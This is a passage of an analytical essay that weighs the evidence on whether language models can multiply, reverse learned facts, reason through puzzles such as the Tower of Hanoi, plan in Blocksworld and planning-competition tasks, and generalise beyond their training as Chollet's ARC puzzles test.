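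Marcus had based his claim on MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got about 85% of five-digit multiplications right, against 5% for ChatGPT, and did worse as the numbers grew. Marcus pointed out that any pocket calculator would score 100%. But his conclusion that language models never acquire a general method went too far. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examined the errors of the Qwen2.5 models. The small ones did better on problems that appear in ordinary text, as memorisation would predict. As the models got larger, more of their wrong answers were off by exactly a multiple of ten up to 100, the kind of slip people make in long multiplication. This is indirect evidence that the larger models were following something like the school method, if imperfectly. The claim that language models multiply only by similarity is refuted, though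 the claim that a language model on its own is less reliable than a calculator still stands.

### Tom Cruise's mother

The reversal curse is a stranger failure because it concerns an inference so simple that people hardly notice making it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 facts for each direction they tested and 30 paraphrases of each fact. For facts learned with the description first, GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when it gave the name and asked for the description. For facts learned with the name first, GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when the question gave the description. Larger models and more data did not help.

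The researchers also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it couldn't name her son. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid giving information about private individuals.

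Next-token prediction causes this failure. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more probable after his, but doesn't necessarily make his name more probable after hers. GPT-4 can reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows a limit on how these models store facts, but provides little evidence about whether they can draw conclusions from facts in the prompt.

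Changing the training can largely remove the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A new training method then raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) noted that the failure persisted in models trained on trillions of tokens. It reported much better results from training on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact.

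These experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, and AI companies seldom reveal enough about their training to show whether they use such methods. The original finding still holds for the kind of training that Berglund and colleagues studied, but it doesn't prove that language models can't reverse a statement.

### Five small kiwis

GSM8K is a popular set of school-level math word problems, so models may score well on it because they saw the questions in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A model that understood the method should do equally well on every version. Most of the 25 models they tested did somewhat worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, fell from 87% to 79%, while GPT-4o, the strongest ordinary chatbot in the study, went from 95% to 94.9%. The researchers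 acknowledged that the general decline would not be statistically significant under a different but defensible test.

GSM-Symbolic also tested models on longer questions. One question asked for the cost of a phone call, and harder versions added another price change and then a discount. When questions had two extra clauses, the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 82% to 45%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, released a month before the paper, went from 93% to 94%. So the paper's own results for the best model did not fit the claim that harder questions reveal a lack of reasoning.

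The most striking result came from adding an irrelevant fact to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. On questions like this, GPT-4o scored 63%, o1-mini 66% and o1-preview 77%, compared with about 95% on the original problems. Showing the models worked examples of the same question without the irrelevant fact generally did not help.

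This was the best evidence in the paper, although some of the questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Both o1 models subtracted the donated food before comparing the costs, which the researchers counted as wrong. But a person might read the question that way too, since school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers.

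Problems too new to have been in the training data provide a more general test of the hypothesis behind *GSM-Symbolic*. In *The Token Games* (2026), language models write puzzles for one another. GPT-4o solved 127 of the 611 it faced, or 21%, while GPT-5.4 solved 450 of 455, or 99%. The models did not all face the same puzzles, and the test does not measure how easily an irrelevant fact misleads them. But a system that could only copy familiar solutions would have trouble scoring 99% on puzzles that another model had just written. The Apple hypothesis is outdated as a description of current models. The figures for the kiwi questions remain accurate for the models of 2024, and they are still a good reason to test any system with irrelevant details before relying on it.

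### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 several of the same Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested the new reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder one piece at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

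The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers gave them no tools. All did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. Claude nearly always solved the five-disk tower but failed at around eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the algorithm made no real difference. The researchers suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

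*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, found two serious flaws. First, one of the other puzzles was sometimes impossible. It asks pairs of actors and agents to cross a river without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, this has no solution, but the researchers counted every attempt as a failure. Second, the longest Hanoi puzzles required answers longer than the models could write. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which is more than 320,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, and the limit for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 was 64,000.

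Shojaee and colleagues at Apple later removed the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks, but their main result held. They pointed out that the models were already failing at seven or eight disks, far below the limit, and that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Most models also failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen agreed that the collapse came before the limit, but thought the models were choosing to cut long answers short. That may explain some of the failures, but it doesn't explain a wrong move near the start of a list of moves.

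A better explanation is that small errors add up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test that kept the tower at ten disks, numbered them in a random order to rule out memorised solutions, and varied only how many moves a model had to write. Accuracy still collapsed, but along the curve that accumulating small random errors would produce. The same happened with a number puzzle from *Faith and Fate* when the prompt supplied the full method. Accumulated errors don't explain everything, though, because Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, so the size of the puzzle seems to matter as well as the number of moves.

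Re-tests of single models have mostly confirmed the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) put it at roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used nine kinds of puzzle to test models including the much newer GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. But *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) described a system built from language models that solved the 20-disk tower, making all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. To have even a 50% chance of doing this without correcting any mistakes, a single model would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves. The limit is therefore real for a model working through the moves alone, but people can build systems that overcome it.

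Marcus welcomed the Apple paper, writing in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that it strengthened Kambhampati's criticisms and his own. To the objection that people also make mistakes in long puzzles, he replied that a general intelligence should carry out such procedures reliably, as ordinary computers do. That is a sensible and testable requirement for a machine that will do important work, but it concerns reliability rather than the ability to reason. Many people who can explain why a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves would make a mistake writing them all down. We wouldn't conclude that they can't reason, because the individual moves need hardly any thought once you know the method.

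Lawsen tried to test whether models knew the method separately from whether they could carry it out. He asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk tower, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens. The Apple researchers objected that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared using one to a student using software in an exam on integration. Their objection is reasonable for this puzzle, because a model can reproduce a famous program without working anything out. Writing out a thousand routine moves doesn't require working anything out either, so success at the first task and failure at the second are both weak evidence about whether a model can reason.

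### A matter of degree

People both reason and match patterns, but much of this dispute assumed that a system either reasons or only matches patterns. Mitchell notes that many psychological studies have found that people reason better about familiar situations than unfamiliar ones, though she adds that they can reason abstractly when they have the time and a motive. A language model may likewise follow a method on one problem, recall the answer to another, and mix the two on a third, as GPT-3 did when it reached correct answers to multiplication problems through incorrect steps.

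Kambhampati has warned against treating a model's written steps as a record of its thinking, since steps that look right sometimes end in a wrong answer. Mitchell cites a study in which the written steps did not match the real reason for a model's answer. Both warnings are sound, but steps can be useful even if they don't accurately record the model's thinking. GPT-5's multiplication score rose from 14% to 98% when it could write at length, so the writing plainly helped.

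Arkoudas limited his verdict to GPT-4 "at present". "Utterly" was too strong even then, and the verdict does not hold for later models. The general claim that language models cannot reason is refuted if reasoning means using logical steps to reach a new goal, as Mirzadeh and colleagues defined it. The evidence includes the puzzle duels and *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of 100 questions from a workshop. Every model failed on 41 of them in the first round, but four months after the workshop OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 91. A critic can still say that this isn't "genuine" reasoning, but her claim is untestable unless she names a problem that only genuine reasoning could solve.

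Several narrower findings still hold. Leading models cannot multiply long numbers in a single step, small models make mistakes that large ones no longer make, and a single model working without tools will eventually make an error in a long enough procedure.

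## The claim that they cannot plan

Most planning problems require a system to work out the steps for itself, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, where the method is well known and the hard part is carrying it out. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University and once headed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued from 2022 onwards that language models could not work out the steps on their own, and his group tested many models to support the point. LeCun reached the same conclusion because he thought that any system that writes one token at a time must fail on long answers, as small errors multiply.

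### A plan for three blocks

Planning researchers describe a problem by its initial state, the available actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which change the state. The standard toy problem is Blocksworld, in which a single hand moves blocks around on a table, one at a time. The hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

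Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. This plan works:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Each half of the goal is easy by itself, but doing either half first interferes with the other. If you put A on B first, you have to take it off again before you can move B onto C. If you put B on C first, while C is still on A, then A is stuck at the bottom of the tower. Much of planning is finding an order that avoids such conflicts.

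A program called a validator can check any plan mechanically. It tracks where every block is, confirms that each action's preconditions hold, and compares the final state with the goal. It would reject a plan that began with "pick up A", because C is on top. Kambhampati thought that many papers had credited models with planning because nobody made this check. In a 2023 essay for Communications of the ACM, he pointed out that a chatbot's "wedding plan" can look complete to someone who doesn't intend to carry it out line by line. The model can describe what weddings usually involve, which is useful, but that doesn't guarantee that the steps will fit together.

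### Kambhampati's tests, from GPT-3 to o1

The first version of his group's test appeared in June 2022 in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues. It gave GPT-3 the rules of Blocksworld in English, along with solved examples and a new problem. GPT-3 solved 3 of 500 problems. In one failure, on a related test with seven blocks, the goal listed red on blue, then blue on silver, then black on red, and so on. GPT-3 turned that list into actions in the same order. Its third action was to pick up the blue block, which it had just covered with the red one.

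Despite the paper's title, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote in the conclusion that they were not claiming that language models could never reason effectively about actions and change. They wanted a benchmark on which others could test later models, and the paper became one.

*PlanBench*, the expanded version of Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), used 600 Blocksworld problems. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions solved 41 of them (7%), and GPT-4, added in 2023, solved 206 (34%). (The 12% average that Kambhampati and colleagues later quoted for GPT-4 also covers kinds of problem on which it did worse.) This improvement within a year could mean that the models were learning to plan, or that they had more blocks problems to remember. Kambhampati compared the second possibility to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed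 something about the first candidate who heard it, but now it mostly reveals who has studied lists of interview questions.

To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers changed the words in the problems but kept the rules. In one version "pick up" became "attack", "put down" became "succumb", "unstack" became "feast" and "stack" became "overcome". The six-step plan above would then begin "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B". Another version used random strings. Conventional planning software is unaffected by these changes because it never uses the meanings of the words. GPT-4's score fell from 206 correct plans to 26 with the misleading words and 12 with the random strings.

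A person would also find "feast C from A" confusing, so the drop alone doesn't prove that GPT-4 was only remembering. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a later experiment that is harder to explain away, in which the prompt included the translation back into ordinary words. GPT-4 is good at translating, so it could have turned each problem into plain Blocksworld and scored close to its usual 34%, but it scored 10%. However GPT-4 solved the plain problems, it couldn't combine that method with a simple substitution.

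The same paper tested OpenAI's o1-preview within a week of its launch. The best ordinary language model at the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 63% of the plain problems. No ordinary model solved even 5% of those with misleading words. OpenAI's model solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings.

Valmeekam and colleagues called this a "quantum improvement" and then tested its limits. On 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 24%. Of 100 problems altered to be impossible, it correctly identified 27 and produced a full plan for 54. It also cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free conventional planner, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each. These were fair criticisms of o1-preview as a planning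 tool, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't plan. Kambhampati's own obfuscation test was supposed to settle that question, and o1-preview had solved hundreds of its problems that a system relying on familiar words should have failed.

Later models have nearly saturated the original benchmark. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, two of them obfuscated. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, averaged 77%, and its scores varied widely between sets.

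Some language models still depend on familiar words, however. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the terms in Blocksworld problems a few at a time, without changing the problems themselves. The success rate of the model they tested fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 40% with every name replaced. The model always gave an answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or broke the rules. Even on problems this short, all solvable in 12 steps or fewer, a model that does well with ordinary names may do much worse with unfamiliar ones.

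### 360 new problems

PlanBench's blocks problems have at most five blocks and have been public for years. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test. They took eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks of each kind, 360 in all. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. Other tasks included collecting passengers with a lift, exploring a planet with rovers, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. They later extended the test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

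Each model received the formal description of a task, examples from two other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. A validator checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three conventional planners, each limited to 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Two of these planners had won sections of the 2023 competition. The researchers also gave the models an obfuscated copy of every task, with random strings in place of all the names.

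| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, and solved only 14 fewer when meaningless names replaced the familiar ones. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 41% fewer. Newer models therefore rely less on familiar words, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scores improved only because of better memory.

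The totals don't show how much results varied between kinds of problem. The models did best where a solution repeats a pattern. In Spanner, where someone collects spanners to tighten nuts, GPT-5 and both Gemini 3 models solved all 45 tasks, while the best planner solved 38. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of the rover tasks, compared with 34 for LAMA, a long-established planner. It also failed nine of the lift tasks, all of which the planners solved.

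One limit that Corrêa and colleagues acknowledged is that the language models needed far more computing resources than the planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of specialised memory to run. Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu therefore doesn't make it the better planner in any practical sense. With similar hardware, the conventional programs might well have solved more tasks.

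The random names also disguised the puzzles less well than intended. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised an old puzzle from its structure, for example identifying Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, in a task with no recognisable words. It did this for four of the eight kinds of problem, so memory may have helped there. But its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 on the four kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the four it never identified. If its performance had depended mainly on recognition, the total should have fallen far more on the kinds it never identified.

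Finally, the test accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often took every tower apart, put all the blocks on the table and built the goal from there. That always works and avoids most of the conflicts between goals, but it wastes moves. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and conventional planners are still far better at it.

### Do small errors doom long answers?

If LeCun's argument were sound, such results would have been impossible for long plans. He made the argument in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a January 2024 lecture. It uses the same formula as the argument in *Faith and Fate*, but for single tokens. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1% and n is 1,000, that probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. LeCun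 concluded that auto-regressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether the formula describes a real model. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the formula's assumptions: every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence was a strong assumption, and Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself.

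Assuming that every token is equally likely to be wrong gives too pessimistic an estimate. Once a model has written "the blue block is on top of the yellow", it is unlikely to get the next word, "block", wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context, and argue that serious errors are concentrated in those tokens. If only 90 of an answer's 1,000 tokens could go wrong, each with a 1% chance, the answer would be right about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 could. This calculation is only an illustration, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

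The assumption that errors are independent also fails, but for some models this makes errors accumulate faster than LeCun's formula implies. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number assigned to it. They then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Each turn required only a lookup and an addition, with no planning. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, yet its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, they found that the more mistakes a model could see, the more new ones it made. Larger models had the same weakness. This seems to happen because models are trained to continue text in the same style, even when it is full of errors.

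Reasoning models did not become less accurate when the record contained earlier mistakes, and they could carry out far more steps in one go. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, whereas DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, failed at even four steps when it had to answer without writing anything out first. So LeCun's worry reasonably described many models in use when he gave his lecture, but it applies much less to models trained to reason.

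The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. A model that writes "wait, that block is covered" and tries another move has left the set of correct answers and come back. Dziri and colleagues, whose paper LeCun cites on the same slide, allowed for some recovery in their proof. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) also derives a collapse in long reasoning, but only for a model that follows a single path without backtracking or resets. According to its analysis, dividing the work into segments keeps the uncertainty from building up.

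People can also build error correction into a larger system. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* prompted a model for each move of the Tower of Hanoi separately, discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable, and counted the rest as votes until one move led by a set margin. If the votes are independent and each is right 99% of the time, a wrong move will be the first to lead by four votes only about once in 96 million steps, even if all the wrong votes agree.

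GPT-5's longest plan in the competition tasks is a good test of the formula, because the model produced it without any such help. The plan was valid and used 1,729 steps to direct a lift to deliver passengers to their floors. At an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of writing it without a mistake would be about one in 35 million. For a 50% chance, the error rate would have to be about 0.04% per step, and even lower per token, because each step takes several tokens.

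One success doesn't establish GPT-5's usual error rate, since this was the longest plan from hundreds of attempts and GPT-5 failed on 10 of the 45 lift tasks with ordinary names. LAMA solved all of those tasks in 1,438 steps or fewer, so GPT-5's plan was also at least 291 steps longer than necessary. But anyone who argues that long answers are bound to fail has to explain a correct one of this length, and can do so only by accepting that the error rate is tiny or that errors can be corrected.

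If we accept the tiny error rate, the formula supports a quite different conclusion from LeCun's. The chance of success falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps, which is 69 steps for an error rate of 1%, 693 for 0.1% and about 6,900 for 0.01%. Sinha and colleagues point out that gains too small to notice on a short test can therefore greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. The formula still implies that success becomes unlikely at some length if nobody corrects the errors, but it gives no reason to think that this length is short or will stay the same.

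LeCun was still making the argument in September 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

### Choosing the rhyme first

His 2024 slides also claimed that language models "can't plan their answer". On the Lex Fridman Podcast he explained that an expert driver acts without thinking, while a chess player facing a strong opponent considers the options first. He thought language models could only act like the driver. He expected many systems to be able to plan their answers within a few years, but with a design "extremely different" from that of auto-regressive models. They would start with an abstract representation of an answer, score it with a single number, adjust it until the score improved, and only then turn it into words.

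In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers found a simple kind of advance planning in an ordinary language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how they examined the model's activations as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Activation patterns representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, rather than only when it reached the point where the rhyme was needed.

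As with the board inside Othello-GPT, the researchers then altered the pattern to see whether it affected the output. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", although this no longer rhymed. The earlier words in the line also changed to lead sensibly to the new ending, so the model had chosen the last word in advance and was writing the line to fit it.

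The experiment refutes the simplest version of the claim, that a system that outputs one token at a time can't prepare anything beyond the next one. Pretraining encourages this preparation because guessing how a line of verse will end makes the words in the middle easier to predict. But choosing one word a line ahead is much simpler than arranging 477 blocks, and the experiment doesn't show how reasoning models solve planning problems.

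LeCun's more general prediction has also failed. He said that auto-regressive prediction would not produce the system he wanted, one that spends more effort on hard problems than on easy ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produces its reasoning one token at a time, reasoned at much greater length on the competition tasks when their names were meaningless, sometimes reaching its limit of about 65,000 tokens. LeCun had dismissed generating many candidate answers and choosing among them as "incredibly wasteful". That method is still a way of planning, but he had a point about the waste, given what reasoning models cost to run.

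### What is left of the dispute

Kambhampati responded to o1 by dividing language models into two classes. He and his co-authors had described ordinary models as "approximate retrievers", which find something close to the right answer in what they learned during training. They thought o1 was fundamentally different because it had been trained to be an "approximate reasoner", so they called it a large reasoning model. He had mentioned the exception for step-by-step training months before o1 appeared, which counts against the suspicion that he changed his claim to accommodate it. Later results partly support the distinction. GPT-4.1, an ordinary model from 2025, solved 20 of the 360 competition tasks and none of the obfuscated ones, while reasoning models from the same year solved between 157 and 233.

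Since 2025 he has focused more on why reasoning models succeed than on whether they do. He argues that training with an automatic checker builds some of the checker's knowledge into the model. He had earlier recommended a system in which a language model proposes plans and a separate program tests them while the system is in use. Reasoning models learn from similar tests during training.

His group has also found new support for his warning against treating a model's written steps as its thinking. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), they trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search. Models trained on steps from a different maze did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better. This doesn't make a model's final plan less valid, because a validator checks only the actions.

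In his original critique, he wrote in Communications of the ACM that training a model further on planning problems would merely turn planning into retrieval from memory, even if its scores improved. This claim is untestable as stated, because no score after such training could count as evidence of planning. But he had also proposed a test that could count against his claim, which was to change the names in a problem and see whether the model could still solve it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan by that test.

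The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves is therefore refuted if it covers every model that writes one token at a time without an outside checker, which is how most people understood it. LeCun's prediction that compounding errors would rule out long correct answers is also refuted. The results for GPT-3 and GPT-4 were accurate but no longer describe the best models. If the claim covers only models without reasoning training, it is still true that they cannot plan reliably, but GPT-4.1's 20 valid plans show that "cannot" was too strong even for them.

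Kambhampati's practical advice has aged better than his slogan. He recommended using language models to propose plans or translate problems into formal terms, and leaving other software to guarantee that the plans work. That is still sensible for anyone who has to act on a plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, whereas a conventional planner is built to return only plans that work. The researchers knew which tasks Gemini had failed because a validator had checked its answers.

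## The claim that they are narrow

The conventional planners that Gemini competed against are obviously narrow. LAMA, for example, can direct a lift or stack blocks, but it can't translate a letter. After ChatGPT appeared, many people called it narrow too. Writers on AI usually distinguish narrow systems, which do particular tasks, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), and since ChatGPT clearly wasn't AGI, people concluded that it must be narrow.

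### One task or one medium

EBSCO's *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, a reference article that describes the field as of 2023, gives "playing chess or generating text" as examples of the specific tasks that narrow AI can do. VentureBeat wrote that ChatGPT "has the markings of artificial narrow intelligence", meaning AI built for specific tasks. In March 2023 Chomsky and colleagues allowed that such programs might be useful "in some narrow domains". BTW Media, a technology news site, argued that ChatGPT was narrow because it couldn't reason about anything except text and couldn't apply its knowledge to completely new problems.

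The label "narrow" was an awkward fit for language models from the start. Madiega (2023) wrote in *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that scientists largely recognise two broad categories of AI, narrow and general. But the briefing describes ChatGPT as "general-purpose", which doesn't fit comfortably into either category.

Generating text covers many different tasks, such as writing poems, legal documents and code. A chess program can only play chess, whereas GPT-3 could attempt any task that a user described in words, as Brown and colleagues showed in 2020. If "narrow" means limited to one task, the claim is false, and it was already false of ChatGPT when people made it.

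The range of tasks language models can do has since become much wider. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 per calculation. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model also scores 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and can operate ordinary office software and fill in a US tax return.

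In November 2026 OpenAI also reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists normally use specialised models for this. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News, summarising a report in Nature, said that about 11% of the designs bound. Specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so these results show less clearly than the physics results what a general model can do alone.

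The claim that these systems work in only one medium was true of ChatGPT in 2022, which read and wrote only text, but it is now outdated. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen.

### Skill that money can buy

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and was then a researcher at Google, made a stronger case. He could accept everything in the last three paragraphs and still call the models narrow, because he doesn't think a long list of skills amounts to intelligence.

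Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. Suppose two people get the same mark in a French exam, one after ten lessons and the other after ten years. Their marks show that their French is about equally good, but not that the first person learned it faster.

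This is why he thought playing chess well shows intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers did the learning.

He applied the argument to language models in June 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*). He said a model stores a huge number of small "programs", or methods for solving particular kinds of problem, and answers a question by fetching one that fits and filling in the new details. His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five places, which are common in examples on the web, but failed at nine. A system that had the general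 method would find all shifts equally easy.

On this view, larger models store more methods but are no better at making new ones. Chollet granted that a large enough store of methods could automate almost any job, provided the job never changed. But he thought real life changes too much for any amount of training to cover every situation in advance.

Patel objected that nobody says a child has "memorised" algebra if she can solve any algebra problem you give her. Chollet replied that much of what people learn at school is memorisation, but that people can also work out a new method when they don't already know one. They agreed that people and models both do some of each, so the dispute came down to what happens when a task is really unfamiliar. That is hard to test with a model trained on much of the web. Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass" of cases in which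 a model adapted on the fly to tasks unlike anything in its training data.

### Coloured grids

Chollet had already designed a test for this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and you have to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid might show a red square and a blue bar near the top, and the second might show both on the bottom row. The rule is that objects fall, so you draw the new grid with its objects at the bottom. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and what counts as an object, and he made each one different so that memorised solutions would not help.

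At first the results fitted Chollet's theory well. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC score rose only from 20% to about 34%. One of the leading systems in mid-2024 was a small language model that Jack Cole had trained on millions of artificial ARC puzzles. It also adjusted its parameters for each test puzzle before answering. Chollet told Patel that without this adjustment such a model would score 1 or 2%.

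In the same interview, he doubted that any language model would reach 80% within a year. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored 53%, so his prediction held only for models the public could buy.

Patel had suggested to Chollet that reinforcement learning, or more computation at the time of answering, would be a fairly simple addition to existing models. Chollet disagreed that this was a detail, saying "It is everything." Both turned out to have a point, since the ordinary models did fail without the addition, but OpenAI made it work within six months.

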